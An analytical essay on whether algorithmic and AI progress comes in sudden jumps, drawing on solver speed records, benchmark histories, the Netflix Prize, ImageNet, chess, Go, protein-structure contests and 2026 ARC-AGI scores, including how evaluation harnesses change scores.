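
| Year | Growth in the number of steps | Factor saved on the previous algorithm | Share of log-scale progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | first algorithm | none |
| by 1979 | n² | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| by 1979 | n log n | about 50,000 | 39% |
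| 1982 | n | about 20 | 11% |

All the progress came within about five years of the first algorithm. Progress in other families took much longer. Even in the 1970s, researchers improved only 34 per cent of the families that already existed, and the rate fell in later decades. If an algorithm's steps grew with the cube of the problem's size, the chance of an improvement to the square was about 1.5 per cent a year.

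Yearly averages hide such gaps. The median algorithm family improved by 15 per cent a year for problems of a million items, or by a factor of about 270 over forty years. A single discovery could easily account for all of that improvement, with no progress in the other thirty-nine years.

The definition behind these figures leaves out almost everything that would make progress look smooth. It doesn't count a new version that runs twice as fast on problems of every size, or an approximate method that gives good answers quickly. The first algorithm in a family was often brute force, so the first big step may only have replaced something that nobody relied on. The figures would make Christiano's estimate of 10 per cent from jumps far too low only if they described the progress that users see.

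A large theoretical improvement can also have little practical effect. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints, never requires exponentially many steps. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made his method perform satisfactorily in practice, despite serious attempts. Sherry and Thompson's study is therefore good evidence that theoretical improvements come in large jumps, but weaker evidence about the speed of the software people use.

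### The solver release of 1998

Integer programming software has a rare release-by-release record of its practical speed. An integer program is a problem of finding the best plan when some choices must be whole numbers, such as how many factories to open. Airlines, oil companies and manufacturers pay for software that solves these problems, so integer programming is a commercially valuable part of combinatorial optimisation, one of the fields Christiano had in mind when he made his estimate.

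Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, describes running twelve versions of CPLEX, a leading solver, on identical computers. He gave each version up to 30,000 seconds for each of 1,892 real problems and averaged the ratios of their times. From 1991 to 2007, software changes alone made CPLEX more than 29,000 times as fast. Most new versions were clearly faster than the last, but version 6.5, released in 1998, was more than ten times as fast as its predecessor.

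Bixby attributes this to about thirty years of theory that commercial developers had barely used. An important part concerned cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional plans without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published algorithms based on them in 1957. In the 1980s, research teams modified commercial solvers and showed that such methods worked on real problems that had seemed intractable. A research solver called MINTO used cutting planes systematically from about 1991. Yet commercial solvers still used largely the same basic methods as in the 1970s. Bixby thinks the success of the early programs had led to stagnation.

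Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future Part 2* credits Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu with leading the work on version 6.5. Gu had only recently joined the team. The two later founded Gurobi, a rival solver company, with Bixby, so this is their own company's account. Bixby believes the leading researchers of the time would have said a general-purpose solver could not do what version 6.5 did.

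This is close to what Yudkowsky describes. Many people were working on integer programming and customers were paying for faster solvers, yet a large gain went unused for years because few people were putting the theory into commercial software. But the team achieved the gain by combining many known ideas in a single release, like the laboratory in the earlier example that saves up its improvements, rather than by overtaking the field with one brilliant idea. Someone who had followed the research programs would have seen many of the gains coming. Bixby also compared successive versions of one company's product, which may have jumped more than the best solver available anywhere.

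On a logarithmic scale, the 1998 release accounted for about 22 per cent of the progress from 1991 to 2007. The next-largest step, a nearly 5.5-fold gain in 1994, accounted for another 17 per cent. Each share is above the 10 per cent that Christiano guessed for all big jumps together, although he never said how big a jump had to be to count.

The 1998 step is less remarkable given how few releases there were. Twelve versions give eleven steps, and if their sizes followed the thin-tailed exponential distribution from the model of research above, the largest would account for 27 per cent of the total on average. The 1998 step accounted for slightly less, 22 per cent. The record therefore gives no reason to think that solver improvements are heavy-tailed, even though one of them was tenfold.

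Later releases brought more even gains. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, lists six successive gains for Gurobi between 2009 and 2015, ranging from 1.3 to 2.4 times. When those are included, the 1998 release accounts for about a sixth of log-scale progress since 1991. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the field's progress as cumulative and says that no single technique explains it.

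People have used the same record as an example of smooth progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) fits it with a doubling of speed every 13 months for 21 years and calls the trend surprisingly consistent, though it notes that averaging over many problems explains part of the consistency. The largest step in the record, a tenfold gain, equals 3.6 years of progress at that pace. AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity, even though it surprised experts.

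The same would be true in many other areas of computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that algorithmic improvements often have the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a single gain of 32 to 1,000 times.

Experts also misjudged how much progress was left in linear programming, where fractions are allowed. By the mid-1980s, many thought that its software had gone about as far as it could. But a new and practical method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984 revived interest in the subject, and developers unexpectedly improved the old simplex method about as quickly as the new one. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one solver about 3,300 times faster. Bixby then saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms up to 2012. A forecaster who extended the recent trend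 would have been badly wrong both in the mid-1980s and in 2004.

### The missing headcounts

None of these studies measures how many people were working on each problem, so none can directly test whether crowded fields jump less. Grace explained in 2013 that effort is hard to measure. Even if one person writes a chess program, we don't know how many hours they spend on it or how many of the ideas come from other programmers. She assumed that effort stays roughly constant over a few years, so that a sudden change in progress must have another cause. That assumption is reasonable for most chess programs but clearly wrong for the Manhattan Project.

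Without headcounts, a lack of progress is also hard to interpret. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the families that never improved may have received little attention, already had the best possible algorithm, or remained too hard. A large jump might still be possible in a neglected family, but not in one that already has the best possible algorithm.

The integer-programming record would be a good place to start, since only a few companies sold the leading solvers and someone could probably reconstruct the size of their teams. The result would depend on whom they counted, because many people were publishing on integer programming in 1997 but almost nobody may have been putting cutting planes into commercial solvers.

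Testing Christiano's claim also requires counting researchers before the jump, because jumps attract people. For superconductors, that means using numbers from 1985. Anyone who counted in 1988 would have found many researchers working on a measure that had just jumped, and might have concluded that having many researchers causes jumps.

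## Jumps in the records of machine-learning benchmarks

Unlike the histories of explosives and superconductors, machine-learning contests usually come with a published list of entrants, so we can compare the size of an improvement in the record with the number of teams that were trying to beat it. But few cases are well documented, and the largest survey of benchmarks counts improvements without recording how many teams were competing.

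### A thousand score histories

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) analyses results from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from published research. The journal version covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, while an earlier version covered 1,688. The data end in about 2022, so they exclude later language models.

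To compare benchmarks with different scoring rules, they expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's whole improvement:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

Suppose the successive records on a benchmark are 60, 62, 63, 75 and 76. The total improvement is 16 points, so the four steps make up 12.5, 6.25, 75 and 6.25 per cent of it.

This makes steps comparable, but a large r need not mean a large improvement. If a record goes from 90.0 to 90.1 and then to 90.5, the second step has an r of 80 per cent even though it is only 0.4 points. A step's r can also change years later. If somebody scores 92 on the benchmark in the earlier example, the total improvement doubles and the 75 per cent step becomes a 37.5 per cent step.

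They also sorted score histories by shape, using a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that groups similar curves. They kept only histories with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks. There are more histories than benchmarks because some benchmarks have several scoring rules.

| Shape the group most resembled | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
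| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 22 per cent is a share of histories, not the chance that a benchmark will jump in a given year. It also doesn't measure how big the bursts were, because the method rescales the scores before comparing shapes. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress was prone to "unforeseen bursts", but they identified the bursts afterwards and did not check whether anyone had forecast them.

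Missing results probably make the histories look more abrupt than they were. If a record rises from 70 to 80 in five equal steps and the website misses the first four, the history shows a single ten-point jump. To estimate how much the website had missed, Ott and colleagues randomly sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited any of twenty benchmark datasets, and found that 14 reported a new record. That rate implies about 291 record-setting papers among the 7,595, but the website had only 95, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could easily be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

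The bursts also aren't independent. In language processing, improvements were modest until 2018, then large ones clustered around 2018 and 2019. One new method can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks in the same year, so 241 bursts may come from far fewer advances. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated, so early saturation, at least, is still common.

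### Bursts that nobody was trying to cause

Christiano's claim is about fields where many people are making steady progress, so a burst on a little-used benchmark doesn't count against it. If three teams try a benchmark in five years and a fourth easily beats them all, the record shows stagnation followed by a burst, even though few teams ever worked on the benchmark. Ott and colleagues list a lack of research interest as one possible cause of stagnation.

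Many of the paper's benchmarks were little used. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 5 per cent of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others together, and in language processing the figure was 10 per cent. The paper's example of continuous growth is ImageNet, one of the most heavily used benchmarks in the field, and its example of a late burst is PROTEINS, a much more specialised one. Christiano would expect this contrast, but the two examples were chosen to illustrate different shapes of progress, so they are very weak evidence for his view.

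A researcher could split the data by number of entrants, counting for each benchmark the teams that had published results in the two years before its largest step, including teams that didn't set a record. The supplementary files list each benchmark's group, and *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying database of tasks and results.

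The formula for relative improvement would be a poor measure of jumps in such a test. A history with five records has four steps, which must average 25 per cent of the total improvement, while a history with 41 records has forty steps, which must average 2.5 per cent. Popular benchmarks would therefore seem smoother simply because people had reported more records on them. Years of past trend would be a better measure, although many of the histories are too short to have a reliable trend.

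### Established groups set most records

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, used the papers behind about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to identify communities of researchers and institutions that worked together. Communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they kept trying, spanned several institutions and combined universities with companies. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021) adds that including a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook also improved a community's chances.

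Record-setters on these popular benchmarks were typically not unknown newcomers. This fits Christiano's view that newcomers who jump ahead of the competition account for a minority of progress. But established groups may set more records partly because they make more attempts. A group with a 5 per cent chance of a record on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of setting at least one in ten attempts.

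The finding is also much weaker evidence about giant jumps than about ordinary records. Ott and colleagues, for example, use "jump" for any increase in the state of the art, so a persistent group that adds a tenth of a point every few months can set most of the records while an outsider makes the one large step. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn against extrapolating beyond the benchmarks they selected. To see how large steps relate to the number of researchers working on a benchmark, we have to look at individual records.

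### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize was one of the most crowded machine-learning contests. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings with 10 per cent less error than its own system, Cinematch. More than 40,000 teams registered and over 5,000 submitted valid predictions.

| Date | Best improvement on Cinematch | Gain since the previous date |
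|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0% | |
| October 2007 | 8.43% | 8.43 points |
| October 2008 | 9.44% | 1.01 points |
| July 2009 | 10.06% | 0.62 points |

The easy gains in the Netflix Prize came first, as Christiano's argument predicts. Several teams beat Cinematch within two weeks, but the last 0.62 percentage points of improvement took about nine months. The winners were seven people from three teams that had merged, and their final entry blended the predictions of many models. Another merged team matched their score to four decimal places but submitted about twenty minutes later.

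The prize is particularly useful because it helps with the objection that crowding is only a sign of smooth progress. The money attracted the crowd, so we don't have to assume that people came because they had seen many small improvements to make. However, there was no public record of scores on the task before the prize, so we can't tell whether the crowd made the steps smaller. The rules also encouraged smooth progress, because Netflix required the winners of its annual progress prizes to publish their methods, which let everyone else start from the same point.

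The target was also only a 10 per cent improvement. Once a team passed it, all teams had 30 more days to submit entries, so there was little chance to see whether a very different method would have done far better.

### ImageNet before and after AlexNet

ImageNet's contest was much smaller. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 21 teams in the first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The table gives the winning error rates for systems that used only the supplied training images.

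| Year | Winner's error | Share of errors removed in a year | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 7.3% |

AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was the largest in percentage points, but the 2014 winner removed a larger share of the remaining errors. AlexNet stands out because there had been so little progress the year before. It looks more like the first year of much faster progress than an isolated leap. By 2014 nearly all the teams were using the same kind of neural network.

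In the two later contests, more teams competed and the winner's lead was smaller, but the yearly steps were still large. The runner-up made about 60 per cent more errors than AlexNet in 2012, but only about 10 per cent more than the winner in 2013 and 2014. The model of research above predicts small leads and large steps when many teams pursue the same productive idea.

The ImageNet (2012) results list only six teams in the main task, and their methods were less diverse than that number suggests. Several of AlexNet's strongest rivals were improving much the same method, which summarised each image with a technique called Fisher vectors, and the second, third and fourth teams were within one percentage point of each other. AlexNet's three-person team, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network, an approach that the other leading entrants had neglected. Training took about a week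 on two graphics processors, so the team didn't need a large budget.

AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend, but the earlier trend consisted of a single yearly change, between the contests of 2010 and 2011. On the plain error scale, AlexNet was about three years early. It would have been 6.4 years early if the 2011 winner's error had been one point higher, and only a year and a half early if that error had been one point lower. The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 image categories between those two contests, which alone might have moved the error by a point.

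The PASCAL VOC contest, which began in 2005, would give a better idea of how fast image recognition had been improving, though it had only 20 categories. Until someone makes that comparison, AlexNet is weak evidence of a break in the trend, even though it is good evidence of a large step.

A later ImageNet task, object detection, had a similar jump. In this task, a program has to find every instance of an object as well as name it. The best score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that extra training data accounted for only one to four points of the increase. But the contest was held once a year, which made the jump look more sudden than it was. Between the two contests, a method called R-CNN scored 31.4 when trained on the 2013 data, so anyone following the research would already have known about roughly 40 per cent of the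 increase.

### Thirty-four years of chess ratings

Computer chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has programs play each other and rates them with the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how many points the stronger player will score. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, but it found a four-year jump in 2008, which stood out because progress was otherwise so regular.

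The leading chess program's rating rose from about 1,630 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of 57 points a year. At the end of 2008 the new leader, Rybka 3, was rated 3,238, more than 300 points above the previous record. With a lead that large, a program would be expected to score about 85 per cent in a match.

The association had introduced faster computers at about the same time, and the average program gained 120 points. On two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, Rybka's jump was smaller by roughly that amount. Subtracting 120 points leaves a gain of about 180, which corresponds to an expected score of 74 per cent and a little over three years of progress at the old rate. This comparison still slightly understates Rybka's improvement, because the old rate includes earlier gains from better hardware.

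Rybka was mainly the work of one programmer, Vasik Rajlich, with a few collaborators. It competed with dozens of other programs, several of them commercial, in a field that had been improving steadily for over twenty years. There was little money in the field, but people who cared about chess programs had not neglected it. Rybka's jump, equal to two to four years of progress, is therefore a modest counterexample to Christiano's view, and the only one in this record of more than three decades.

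The record ends in 2018, so it leaves out the change that came in 2020, when the leading program, Stockfish, began using a neural network to judge positions. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) continues the series to 2023, so the same test could include that change.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Grace found that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year. In 2015, the strongest programs could beat some professionals when given a four-stone handicap. That October, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil without a handicap, and the following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

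DeepMind's AlphaGo papers in *Nature* rate older Go programs and successive versions of AlphaGo on one Elo scale. According to the papers, 230 points is roughly one amateur rank, which is about one handicap stone.

| Program | Date | Rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program tested | 2015 | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo on one machine | October 2015 | 2,890 | 4 |
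| AlphaGo on many machines | October 2015 | 3,140 | 5 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 14 |

At one stone a year, AlphaGo's first public result equaled four or five years of progress, and the version that played Lee Sedol about eight. Both figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Christiano's estimate of a few years and Yudkowsky's statement that AlphaGo broke the trend are both right. The conversion is less reliable for later versions, because handicap stones are worth more to stronger players and programs that mostly play each other can get inflated ratings.

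More computing power during games explains only a small part of the jump. The larger version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and it was about one rank stronger than the single-machine version, which used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. Most of the gain was therefore available on a machine that a university could have bought. Developing and training the system took more resources. DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, while one person, Rémi Coulom, wrote Crazy Stone.

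AlphaGo also improved quickly after the Fan Hui match, gaining more than seven ranks in fifteen months, compared with about one on the old trend. As with AlexNet, the initial jump was followed by a faster rate of progress, so a forecast that treated the first result as a one-off gain would have been far too low for the next two years.

### Protein structures in 2018 and 2020

Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with Christiano's view, because many groups had long worked on the problem and it matters to biology and medicine. Since 1994, researchers have run a contest called CASP every two years, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. About a hundred groups, most of them academic, entered in both 2018 and 2020.

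The contest scores a prediction from 0 to 100, roughly by the percentage of the protein's building blocks that are close to their correct positions. For the hardest targets, those with no known similar structure, the best group's median score was around 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018, and its program AlphaFold scored nearly 59. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a largely redesigned system, scored 87.

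A forecaster could have expected a much better result in 2018 by following progress on predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, an important step towards finding the whole shape. Many groups were by then using neural networks for this step, and the best groups' accuracy on it rose from 27 per cent in 2014 to 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018. Scores for complete structures, however, had hardly moved for a decade. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had worked on the problem, judged that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, which would mean the result came two years early.

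The 2020 step was larger. On an S-shaped scale like the one Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores, the rise from 40 to 59 is about 0.77 units and the rise from 59 to 87 is about 1.54. Even extrapolating the fast progress of 2016 to 2018 would have predicted only half the gain. Extrapolating the flat trend of the previous decade would have been wrong by far more, though the error can't be expressed in years, because a flat trend would never have reached 87. The targets change from one contest to the next, so small differences between years mean little, but that can't explain a rise of 28 points.

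AlphaFold 2's lead was also large. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom, while the next best group's was 2.8. Both the step and the lead were large even though a hundred groups competed and all of AlphaFold 2's competitors had had two years to learn from the first AlphaFold, which had been published.

With a hundred groups, protein-structure prediction was far more crowded than ImageNet was in 2012, though most of the groups were small laboratories and their combined budget was tiny compared with that of the semiconductor industry, which Christiano often used for comparison. He could reasonably say that the field was less competitive than he expects transformative AI to be. But he also said that a single example from a field only a few orders of magnitude less competitive would seriously challenge his view, and protein-structure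 prediction might be close enough to qualify.

### Rich newcomers in poor fields

The records in Go and protein structure prediction suggest that the largest jumps come when a well-funded laboratory enters a field where nobody has spent much, as Christiano argued about Go. If so, he could still expect smooth progress in fields where well-funded laboratories already compete.

| Record | Competitors | Winner | Size of the step |
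|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | over 5,000 teams | seven people from three merged teams | small after the first year |
| Chess, 2008 | dozens of programs | one main programmer | 2 to 4 years early |
| ImageNet, 2012 | six teams | three university researchers | 3 to 6 years early, on a very short trend |
| Go, 2015 | dozens of programs, mostly by small groups | DeepMind | 4 or 5 years of progress |
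| Protein structure, 2018 | about 100 groups | DeepMind, as a newcomer | about 2 years early |
| Protein structure, 2020 | about 100 groups | DeepMind, on its second entry | twice the previous step |

The explanation fits Go well and the first AlphaFold fairly well. It doesn't fit ImageNet or chess, where the winners had no unusual budget. It also fits AlphaFold 2 poorly, since DeepMind was no longer a newcomer in 2020 but its second step was twice as large as its first. Rapid growth in DeepMind's spending could still explain the second step, but that explanation wouldn't depend on the laboratory being new to the field.

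Two comparisons suggest that money was not enough and that ideas mattered a great deal. Facebook, another rich company, was also working on Go in 2015, but its program was no stronger than the best existing ones. Its team had only two people, however, so its effort was not equal to DeepMind's. In protein structure prediction, a university group led by David Baker released RoseTTAFold in the summer of 2021, and it came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group had far less computing power than DeepMind, but it had heard DeepMind outline its method at the end of 2020. Since academics nearly matched the result within about eight months of hearing the main ideas, a shortage of computing power was probably not what had held them back in the previous decade.

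DeepMind may still have needed its money to find those ideas. A large team with plenty of computing power can test many designs before choosing one, and anyone who copies the result skips most of that testing. AlphaFold 2's final training run took only a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, but that excludes the earlier experiments.

The table can't show how the size of a step depends on the number of competitors, because it has only five contests, most of them famous partly for a large step, and DeepMind won in three of the six rows. The Netflix Prize had by far the most teams and the smoothest progress after its first year, as Christiano would predict. But the protein contest had many more competitors than ImageNet and produced at least as dramatic a step.

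The number of teams is also a poor measure of effort. About a hundred groups entered the protein contest both before and after DeepMind arrived, so counting teams would show almost no change. Annual spending, or the number of people working full time on the problem, would show whether effort had jumped before the score did.

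## When a leap in a score is not an algorithmic jump

In 2026 the best scores on some AI benchmarks rose much faster than in any of the contests described so far. The most striking case is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the ARC Prize Foundation designs to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, a system looks at a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, so the system must discover the goal as well as the rules.

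The best score on the second version, which the foundation described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 84.6 per cent in February 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.50 per cent on the third version when the foundation released it in March 2026. The best score reached 30.16 per cent in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7 per cent in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

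Broader measures moved far less. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months later, scores 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. On another broad index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra the same score as its main competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, though Astra used about a third as much output text per task. A sudden rise in general ability therefore can't fully explain how Astra doubled the ARC-AGI-3 record.

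### Equal steps in ability

Much of the suddenness comes from the S-shaped curve relating a system's ability to its score. Suppose the best system's ability, relative to the difficulty of the tasks, rises by two units every year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1% | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 4 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 22 points |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 46 points |
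| 4 | 3 | 95% | 22 points |

Growth in ability never speeds up, but someone who projected the first year's gain in score forward would expect 9 per cent in the second year, and the actual score would be 27 per cent.

We can also run the calculation backwards, using the logarithm of the odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), to turn a score s into a position on the curve. The next table lists these positions for successive records on ARC-AGI-3. The Opus 4.8 score comes from *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a copy of ARC Prize's announcement, and the GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

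| System | Score | Gain in points | Position on the curve | Gain in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | | −5.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | −4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | −2.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The last step was more than thirty times the first in percentage points, but the four steps are nearly equal on the curve, and Astra's is slightly smaller than the two before it. ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. That may be true of how Astra plays, but these scores don't show a break between Astra and its predecessors.

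But the curve doesn't explain the speed. The record moved 5.8 units in just over five months, a period in which the Epoch index would have risen by about six points at its usual pace. For general ability alone to explain this, ARC-AGI-3's curve would have to be so steep that the leading models went from 10 to 90 per cent in about four months of ordinary progress. By the same calculation, ARC-AGI-2 took seven or eight months.

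A curve can be that steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a system that can solve one of them will soon be able to solve most of the others. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two finished, which may have made the games more alike in difficulty. But the scores would look the same if laboratories had been improving faster at unfamiliar games than at other things. Testing many models of known general ability on the games could separate the two explanations. If models with equal scores on the Epoch index also do about equally well on ARC-AGI-3, the steep curve is enough to explain the leap.

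Scores near the bottom of the table are also unreliable. ARC Prize tests models on 55 semi-private games, and the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of that game's score. A system would therefore score 0.50 per cent if it completed only about four easy first levels as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, less than half the score of the older Opus 4.6. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls a benchmark "stagnated" when the best models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum. Models can make real progress for several months without their scores on such a benchmark showing it.

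Under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule, a system that became steadily more efficient would also seem to improve suddenly as it approached human efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a capable human tester needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. A system that takes four times as many actions as the human gets 6 per cent for the level, one that takes twice as many gets 25 per cent, and one that takes the same number gets 100 per cent. A run also ends after five times the median human number of actions.

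Efficiency seems to have mattered less in practice than the scoring rule suggests. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to finish games while wasting many actions, but found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Most of the rise must then have come from models working out more of the games, and the squaring contributed little.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

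Researchers had already argued over how much of a sudden gain comes from the scale used to measure it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic problems as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

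Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these scores gave no credit for partly correct answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 11 per cent of the time. If it gets each digit right 95 per cent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 60 per cent of the time. They found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

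Later work partly restored the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained language models of several sizes and compared them by how well they predicted text. On some tests, the models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring rule gave partial credit. Schaeffer and others (2024) found that multiple-choice scores also depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, which is hard to predict from the model's size even if its confidence in the right answer rises smoothly.

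To forecast such gains, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the leap then appeared in weaker models. From this pattern, they could in some cases predict when models without the extra training would make the same leap, using only models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing power of the first one that succeeded.

This supports Christiano only if somebody makes the smoother measurement in advance. Partial credit shows that a system which fails every ten-digit sum is getting closer to the right answers, so a forecaster who has that measurement shouldn't be very surprised when the system starts to succeed. A forecaster who has only the pass rate can't tell whether the system is close to succeeding. The pass rate is still the measure that matters to a user who needs correct sums.

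### One model, two harnesses

Astra has two official scores from the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize tested the same model both times and changed only the reasoning effort and the harness, the software around a model during a test. The table shows how the score depended on each.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
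|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the standard harness, a model has to write down anything it needs to remember for its next move. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Switching to it raised scores by at least 35 points at every level of effort and made the runs cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

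OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

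News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits it made this mistake in its launch coverage. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7. The right baseline for the 99.9 would be Sol's semi-private score in the better harness, but OpenAI published only Sol's result there on the public games, which ARC Prize made easier on purpose.

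A better harness counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, because it gets more out of the same model without more computing power. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the tripled score reflected an improvement that customers already had. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving should date that gain to when OpenAI built the features, not to when somebody switched them on for a test.

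A harness written for particular games can raise a score without any change to the model. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. In one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from a team at Duke. In another game, it scored 0.0 per cent both ways. The Duke harness contained a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so the 97-point leap mostly reflects its designers' work rather than the model's ability.

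ARC Prize keeps hand-made harnesses like these off its official leaderboard, but expects the best general ideas to end up inside commercial models. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings may create a "parity issue", but that he can accept this if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize also changed the standard test around the time of the Opus 4.8 result, rewording its prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward, so the scores from March and September aren't strictly comparable.

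### Money spent on each answer

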